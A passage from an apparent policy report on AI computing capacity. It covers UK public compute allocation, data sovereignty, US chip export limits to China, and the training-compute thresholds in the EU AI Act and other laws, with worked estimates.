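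For private data centres, the government relies on AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. It has designated five zones, each able to support more than 500 MW. Together they could support at least 2.5 GW, which would cover most of the expected gap. DSIT hopes for at least 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030, more than the roughly 4.6 GW of AI demand in the medium scenario.

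A zone makes building easier but does not guarantee customers. By October 2026, the developers of the North Lanarkshire zone had announced only one tenant, CoreWeave, which Alexander considers vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence. The government has since proposed that ministers, instead of local councils, should decide on data centres above 100 MW, starting from a presumption of consent. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is consulting on its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) until January 2027, and a committee of MPs began examining the draft in December, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

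### Sharing out public compute

Even after a twentyfold expansion, AIRR could not meet every request. In the high scenario, public sector demand alone would nearly fill it, so DSIT concluded that the government would have to prioritize the most important uses.

Public supercomputers usually ration their chips in two steps. Applicants request GPU-hours, and reviewers decide which projects get them and how many. Scheduling software then queues the approved projects' jobs. At 90% availability, Isambard-AI can provide about 43 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 4,300 projects of 10,000 hours each. The example training run from earlier, at 39 million H100-hours, would take nearly the whole machine for a year.

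Small allocations can be very useful. Training RETFound, a model that helps diagnose disease from eye scans, took about a month on 8 to 16 Nvidia A100s, or at most 12,000 GPU-hours. Limited compute and the need to store the data securely still forced its developers to shrink the scans from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128, which left less than 2% of the pixels.

That example is a reason not to cut every request by the same proportion. DSIT reports that applications for a UKRI cluster exceeded its capacity by 350%, so it could have met only about 22% of the requested compute. If every project had received 22%, many would have had too little to finish, and applicants would have learned to ask for more than they needed. Granting the best proposals their full request avoids this, but reviewers must then compare proposals as different as an eye-scan model and a climate simulation.

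Oversubscription is also a poor measure of how much to build. When researchers pay nothing for the chips, some will request compute they would not buy at any realistic price. Others who need it may not apply because they expect to be turned down.

The early evidence from AIRR is more encouraging. An evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which Salmon summarises, found that capacity was sufficient during the first phase, when 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The survey covered people who had used the machines, so it provides little evidence about applicants who were refused.

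Demand has since begun to strain capacity, partly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, gives start-ups time on the same machines. In June 2026, the government also announced funding for compute for open-source developers (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). If officials reserve time for favoured groups, less is left for everyone else, and a published schedule of each group's share would help universities to plan.

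### How the EU and India do it

In 2025 the European Commission proposed to support up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each under joint public and private ownership. It gathered evidence of demand by asking who wanted to build one, and received 76 proposals. These showed strong interest in building with public support, but they are weaker evidence of demand than orders from users would be. Public funders would receive computing time in proportion to their contribution, and the operators would sell the rest. A gigafactory using GB200s would have more than twice the capacity that the UK is aiming for across the whole of AIRR.

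The EU is also considering a law that would require each member state to designate at least one zone for faster data centre construction. The law firm BCLP says in *If you build it, will they come?* that the EU could give "strategic" status to a project that addressed a major shortage of compute. Developers would then have a reason to argue that the shortage was large, so officials would need an estimate from someone else.

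India supplements its public supercomputers by subsidising users of commercial cloud computing. Its government committed $1.3 billion to AI in 2024, with an initial target of at least 10,000 GPUs. Cloud companies offer chips at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. If a GPU-hour cost $2, a user with the full subsidy would pay $1.20, and a subsidy budget of $100 million would support 125 million hours, about three times Isambard-AI's yearly supply.

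Because users pay most of the price, they have little reason to ask for chips they don't need, and the government can see real demand as it grows. But even 60% of the price may be too much for a university department. The scheme also depends on cloud companies having chips to offer, and if a shortage pushed up rental prices, the same subsidy would buy fewer hours.

### Does the computing have to be at home?

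A national gap in computing capacity matters less if users can run their work in another country. Long network delays matter little for training, and electricity costs about four times as much in the UK as in the United States. Hugh Milward of Microsoft asked a UK Parliament committee whether it would be better to train models wherever capacity was available and cheap, and to build capacity in the UK for tasks that had to run there. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells computing in many countries, but the argument is sound for most training and much inference.

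In *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?*, Alderson adds that modern societies already depend on software running in dozens of countries, and that if they lost access to it, losing an AI model would be among the smaller problems. Alderson still supports building data centres in the UK and accepts that some data, such as sensitive health records, may need to stay there.

DSIT's figures suggest that the demand with the strongest case for being met in the UK is small. The public sector accounts for 0.2 GW, about 3% of DSIT's medium estimate of demand in 2030. Some banks, defence companies and other private users also have to keep data in the country, but DSIT found that existing data centres already meet this "sovereign" demand. Most of the 3 GW gap therefore comes from work that could run abroad, with some loss of speed, control or local investment.

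The case for sovereignty is that a country may lose access to foreign AI, and contracts offer little protection if a foreign government can override them. In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain's access to AI could be "cut off at the whim of its partners". Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the committee cited restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. US restrictions on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, had just ended after twelve days.

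Building more data centres in Britain would only partly solve this problem. If a government restricts a model, customers without permission can't use it, no matter where the chips are. Domestic capacity would let them switch to an open model if the owner of the chips agreed. In Britain that owner is likely to be American, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large US companies dominate the construction pipeline. The cloud provider Civo, quoted by the House of Lords Library, warns that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities request data from providers under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored outside the US. Civo sells a British alternative, but its point about jurisdiction is serious.

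Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "sovereign". DSIT uses the word for computing infrastructure in the UK that the government could own or directly control. In a parliamentary debate, the MP Chi Onwurah cited a looser definition, based on the ability to make informed choices, and observed that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft would satisfy it. Onwurah also thought control mattered (Hansard, 2026). By DSIT's definition, a privately owned American data centre in a Growth Zone would narrow the compute gap without adding any sovereign compute.

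The cost depends on which meaning a government chooses. At about $45 billion per gigawatt, filling the expected 3 GW gap would cost about $135 billion, mostly from private investors. A publicly controlled reserve of 0.2 GW would cost about $9 billion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) argues that by 2030 only a handful of countries will have the money, compute and power to lead in AI. A country outside that group could still afford the smaller reserve, but it would also need models it had the right to run and staff to keep them working.

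## Limiting and allocating chip exports

Countries that want their own AI computing mostly have to buy American-designed chips, and the US government restricts who can buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its early rules mainly limited which chips a buyer could have, but since 2025 it has also written rules limiting how many. To set those limits sensibly, BIS needs to estimate what a given number of chips can do.

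### From a training run to a chip limit

Suppose a government wants to stop a buyer from training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It has to estimate how many chips that would take, then express the answer in a unit that covers chips of different kinds. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is:

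TPP limit = training FLOP × 16 ÷ (10^12 × seconds available × utilisation)

At 35% utilisation this gives 588 million TPP, or about 37,000 H100s. The run would take 26,000 H100s at 50% utilisation and 65,000 at 20%. A government should therefore assume high utilisation if it wants to prevent the run, and low utilisation if it wants to be sure a friendly buyer can do it.

A limit on chips can delay a training run but can't prevent it. A buyer with 10,000 H100s could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about eleven months, though leading developers would probably have more advanced models by then.

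### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most ambitious attempt to set such limits. The Biden administration issued it a few days before leaving office, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework.

The Framework sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. The remaining countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, faced limits on how many chips they could buy. The table converts these limits into H100s and shows how long those H100s would take to do 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation.

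| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.4 years |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 67 days |
| One country that gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 33 days |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 84 days |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 10 days |

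Small purchases did not count towards the country cap, according to *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. The chips of approved companies, which had to meet strict security conditions, did not count either.

BIS meant the country cap to let buyers develop any model "short of the frontier". But the 50,000 H100s it allowed could have done 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months if they were in one cluster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that only about two publicly available models had used more than that by April 2025. The cap would have become tighter over time because it was fixed until the end of 2027. It equalled about 0.75% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2024, but only 0.25% a year later.

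The company limits had a clearer basis. BIS estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models and how fast that size would grow, then set each quarter's limit about twelve months behind. The limit for the end of 2026, about 270,000 H100s, is therefore roughly what BIS expected the leading developers to need at the end of 2025. By then, Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, while the company limit was 100,000. At the recent growth rate of the largest sites, that limit was about 16 months behind the campus.

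However, the limit was hardly behind when measured by training compute. In the third quarter of 2026, it would have been 220,000 H100s, enough to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP of GPT-6 Astra's training in under five months. The largest clusters had grown faster than BIS expected, but developers were using much of the new capacity for other work.

The caps would also have determined who got the chips within a country. BIS would have approved most applications until a country reached its cap, then refused the rest, which would have favoured the earliest applicants over those with the best use for the chips. But applicants would have needed a firm purchase order, and licences would generally have lasted one year, so speculators could not have reserved chips as easily as they reserve places in the queue for grid connections.

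Large American companies that BIS approved for worldwide use could put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in the middle group, as long as no more than 25% was outside the allied countries. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 7% of that is 350,000, seven times the basic country cap. Brookings objected that the government would make chips artificially scarce and then choose a few American companies to distribute them.

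BIS also planned to require a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It chose that threshold because companies already stored smaller models all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. It exempted open models, whose weights are published, and closed models less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

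Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. BIS would have controlled fewer of them, because some would be open or otherwise exempt. Many capable models would have fallen below that threshold, including most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### The US rules in late 2026

Direct sales to China now depend on a rule that BIS adopted in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), also limits the volume of each product:

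TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The US total includes everything shipped between the product's launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Another 200,000 American sales would raise the limit by 100,000. As American customers switch to newer chips, the limit for the H200 will stop growing.

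*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the rule would allow about 890,000 GPUs. That is nearly 18 times the Framework's cap for a friendly country such as Switzerland, counting each H200 as one H100 because the two chips do the same amount of arithmetic per second.

BIS did not derive this limit from anything that it wanted to prevent. The 50% guarantees that American customers will get at least twice as much of each product as Chinese ones, but it has no connection to what Chinese developers could do with the chips. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, 890,000 H200s could do 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 2.5 times the estimate for the largest known training run. (No single Chinese company is likely to get them all.)

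Actual sales could be much lower. BIS can refuse any application, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Because memory for AI chips is so scarce, this condition may restrict exports more than the 50% limit does.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data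 centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the 50% limit on direct sales to China.

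### Training and inference need different limits

A training run needs many chips for a few months, whereas a service for users can start with a few and grow. The Framework's country cap of 50,000 H100s was roughly the right size to make a 10^26 FLOP training run difficult. But the same chips could serve about 53 million people a day with the 400-billion-parameter model from the inference example, or about 665 million with a model that has 32 billion active parameters.

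BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for its new rental rule. The rule's threshold is far lower than needed to stop Chinese companies from training leading models abroad, since 760 H100s would take twelve years to do 10^26 FLOP. But the threshold is fairly generous for running models. At 10% utilisation, 760 H100s could serve about 800,000 daily users of the larger model or 10 million of the smaller one.

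The way the rule counts chips also affects training more than inference. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. To train a single model on all 14,000, it would have to connect the sites, and BIS would then probably treat them as linked. But it could serve users by running a separate copy of the model at each site. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese developers may start training at home and running inference overseas.

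Reinforcement learning makes limits on cluster size less effective. The machines that generate attempts at tasks need new parameters only after each round, so they don't have to be in the same cluster as the machines that train the model. If generation takes 80% of the chips, a developer with 100,000 chips could keep 20,000 in one tightly connected cluster and spread the rest over several sites. Experiments and synthetic data generation are also easy to spread out. Limiting each cluster to 20,000 chips would therefore barely slow this developer down, while limiting it to 20,000 chips in total would slow it much more.

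A limit on total chips also forces a developer to choose between developing models and serving customers. Suppose one company held a middle-group country's whole allowance of 50,000 H100s. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 18% of a year's chip time, which is about the usual share of R&D compute for such a run. The company could therefore train one such model a year and do a normal amount of experiments, but it would have no chips left to serve customers.

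Inference also needs a different measure of performance, because TPP measures arithmetic but not memory speed. Nvidia's H20 is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has faster memory. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that H20s did not count towards a country's cap under the Framework, so a country could have bought any number of them to run models. The January 2026 rule accounts better for inference because it also limits each chip's memory bandwidth. Its volume limit still counts only TPP, but this makes no difference while BIS applies the limit to one product at a time.

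The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social networks. The exemption is reasonable if the concern is military use of advanced models, but it makes the rule harder to enforce, because a company could use the same chips to rank videos one month and run a language model the next without changing the TPP count. BIS requires a licence when the use changes, so data centre operators have to know both who their customers are and what they are doing with the chips.

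### How much compute China has and needs

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If that figure is IT load, it corresponds to about 1.0 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. The higher figure is roughly OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. The 890,000 GPUs that the January rule could allow would increase this part of China's supply by roughly 50 to 90%.

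Rented chips are harder to count. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, that would rent 480,000 to 960,000 H100s for one year, or a fifth as many for five years. Some of the lost business may not have been for Chinese customers, but Chinese companies appear to have been renting, or planning to rent, substantial computing power abroad.

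Chips made in China add to the imported supply, so the effect of an import limit depends on how many China makes. If Chinese makers supplied 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year, importing 890,000 H200s would nearly triple that year's supply. If they supplied 3 million, the H200s would add only 30%. Officials therefore need a good estimate of domestic production to judge the effect of a licence, even if they know the import figure exactly.

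Demand is even less certain. Suppose a billion people in China used AI as much as the users in the inference example.

| Type of use | H100s needed, 400 billion active parameters | H100s needed, 32 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, as in the example | 940,000 | 75,000 |
| The same number of coding-agent requests | 12 million | 980,000 |

The H200s could run nearly all of the chat on the larger model, or about 7% of the agent requests. Chinese developers can use smaller models to reduce the number of chips they need, so a shortage would not necessarily stop people from using AI. Developers would find it harder to make up for a shortage of chips for research, because they need chips to find out which smaller models work well.

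### Slower progress or more domestic chips?

Supporters of export limits expect them to slow Chinese AI development. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025) called the Framework essential for competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and urged the government to strengthen it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in export limits. IAPS expects direct chip sales to seriously boost China's most advanced AI development.

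The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) judged the Framework very unlikely to work and warned that it could backfire. BIS never enforced the Framework, so neither this prediction nor Anthropic's was tested.

Limits on chip exports are likely to slow AI development, because a developer with fewer chips has to run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers, whose payments would help fund the next model. The developer can partly compensate with more efficient methods, but developing those takes compute too.

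The opposing argument is that export limits help Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy domestic ones, even if these are worse, which gives domestic makers guaranteed customers and money to improve. Selling H200s to China would take away some of those customers. People who care most about keeping China dependent on American chips might therefore favour sales that people worried about the next few years of AI development would oppose.

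The effect of extra demand for Chinese-made chips depends on whether Chinese factories can expand. The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, of high-bandwidth memory. If those restrictions hold, the extra demand will mostly raise chip prices, but if Chinese companies learn to make the equipment and memory themselves, it will lead to more chips.

Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that export limits reduce China's imports by 890,000 H100-equivalents a year, and that the protected market leads Chinese makers to produce an extra 100,000 in the first year, with the extra production doubling each year after that. After three years, China would have about 2 million fewer H100-equivalents than without the limits. The extra production would exceed the lost imports in the fifth year, and by the end of the sixth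 China would have about a million more than without the limits. People who agree about the chip industry can therefore still disagree about the policy. Those who expect the most important advances in AI within three years have good reason to support the limits, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have reason to worry about them.

Critics fear that a shortage of American chips would drive buyers in the middle group of countries to Chinese suppliers. This objection is weak while China is short of chips, because Chinese chipmakers can sell their whole output at home, but it becomes stronger if they produce enough to have a surplus for export.

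Leaks of restricted chips into China weaken both arguments. The restricted chips that SemiAnalysis counted there have more total computing power than the January rule would allow Nvidia and AMD to sell in China. Chinese developers have therefore lost less compute than the written rules imply, and Chinese chipmakers have had less protection from Nvidia's competition.

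## Setting and applying training-compute thresholds

Export controls limit how many chips a buyer can have. Other laws impose duties on a model's developer if training the model took more than a set amount of compute. The regulator then needs a FLOP count for each model, and has to decide where to set the threshold, what counts towards it and how to check what developers report.

### Why regulators use training compute

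Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) sets out the standard case for these thresholds. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute grows. Erben and colleagues, who make much the same argument for the EU, cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and more people will depend on it, so its failures matter more.

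A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts. Test scores measure capability more directly than compute does, but they are available only once the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check chip use without seeing the model's design or data. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a worse model.

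Compute thresholds also exempt small developers, but this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If chip prices keep falling at the recent rate, a 10^25 FLOP training run that costs about $26 million today will cost about $8 million in three years, and many more companies will be able to afford it.

Heim and Koessler regard training compute as a rough guide to a model's capability and a still rougher one to its risk. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is not twice as dangerous as one trained with 10^25, and a large model that only transcribes speech may pose hardly any risk. They therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They would let a regulator require precautions on the basis of compute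 alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
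| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government on training plans, security and test results | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
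| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Risk assessment and incident monitoring | In force since January 2026 |

The US federal government has abandoned both of its 10^26 thresholds, in the executive order and the Diffusion Framework, and Congress has not enacted a replacement. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. No model known to exceed the order's threshold was released while it was in force, but some developers may have had to report under it because it also covered planned training runs.

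Laws that set the same compute threshold can still differ in which compute they count. California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts in most cases, so a developer may have to report two different totals for one model.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023, and pressure to raise it has been growing. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and reviewing it was among its priorities for 2026, according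 to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July mostly delayed rules for other kinds of AI. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

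Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### What the EU counts

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but gives little detail on how to calculate a model's training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide this detail. They do not bind developers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

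The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from these guidelines. The Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general-purpose, so the Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after removing examples that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research. The higher threshold still covers many models. The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

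The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has unusually broad abilities.

Developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters toward the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, they generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table applies this broader rule to a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters.

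| Work | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and keeping 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded tokens |
| Exploratory experiments | 20 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |

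The total is 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the developer had to count only the synthetic data it kept, the total would be 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply. The Commission includes discarded data because the developer had to generate all of it to find the best part.

The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if anyone can download the data, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Developers close to the threshold could therefore lower their totals by publishing their synthetic data. In the example, this would cut the developer's total to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

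Compute used for exploratory experiments does not count toward the threshold because the experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and any larger model that the new one learns to imitate. The legal count therefore covers far less than the developer's total R&D compute, most of which goes to experiments.

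The decision to count more than pre-training has proved sound. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute and measuring it seemed impractical. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly updates a model's parameters or creates training material specific to that model. Counting only pre-training would miss most of the compute for a model like Cursor's Composer 2.5.

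Generating training data can also take much more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training step would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

### Modified models and continued training

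Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model carries systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit has duties under the general-purpose rules only for its modification. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

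In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold. By May 2026 at least one commercial product, Composer 2.5, was far above it. The rule seems weaker against a series of smaller modifications. If four companies in succession each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, total compute would nearly triple, but on a literal reading of the rule none of them would have reached the threshold.

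When the original developer keeps training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer must keep adding to its compute total after release. A developer that released a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then used another 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month to improve it would reach the systemic-risk threshold after four months.

A developer may also have duties for a model it never sells. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The Act would be harder to apply to a model used only for research.

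### Permitted error and notification

Developers may count operations or work from chip time, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. With a 30% margin, a model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be at the threshold. This margin is small compared with the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best-documented estimates. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest training runs grow by 30% in about two months. The rules on which compute a developer has to include can easily matter more than measurement error.

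A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate compute before pre-training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A notification gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains the method. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold.

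Erben and colleagues compared several moments at which a developer might be said to know that it will cross the line.

| Stage | Time before pre-training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | The most compute it could use |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | Rough size and amount of data |
| Small test runs | 2 to 6 weeks | Tested design and better estimates |
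| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks | Final configuration and a reliable estimate |

Erben and colleagues favour notification when the developer commits chips to a training run. Since training usually takes two to six months, the Commission would hear about a model well before it was finished. The Commission could prepare its tests but couldn't run them until the model existed, so they also recommend reports after training and when the model is final.

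A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on its safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable. This route may be slow to develop, because the Commission has put off work on the criteria for designation, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

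### How growth decides who is caught

At the end of 2023, four models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold. Erben and colleagues use a range of growth rates for training compute, with a midpoint of 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest model would be a tenth of the largest model's compute in about 18 months and a hundredth in three years.

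The record for training compute has grown more slowly. It rose about 19-fold, or 2.9-fold a year, from Gemini Ultra to GPT-6 Astra, which used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Even so, the EU's threshold is now about a hundredth of the record, and developers well behind the leaders can afford to train models that exceed it.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed various training-compute thresholds. They projected the total compute used for AI and assumed that training released models would take 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts from April 2025, with 90% intervals in brackets.

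| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

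Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their 90% intervals. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, including six from the previous two months. At that pace there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, somewhat more than the median forecast. No model is publicly known to have passed 10^27 FLOP, although the median forecast was two by the end of 2026.

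Epoch AI's forecast for 10^26 agrees fairly well with theirs, at around 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Recent counts of actual models are harder to find. Epoch AI's tally of models above 10^25 lists 33, barely more than in April 2025, but it includes only publicly disclosed models. Many developers don't publish their compute, so nobody outside the Commission can say with confidence how many models its threshold now covers.

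The number of models subject to legal duties will differ from these totals. Some developers don't offer their models in the EU, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But companies that heavily modify a model add to the number. Kumar and Manning's data also leave out many less prominent models, which matters more as the threshold falls further below the compute used to train the leading models. Erben and colleagues' projections for the 10^25 threshold, covering August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

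The number of models matters because the Commission's staff have to examine them. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for every two models in the median forecast for the end of 2026.

### Alternatives to a fixed line

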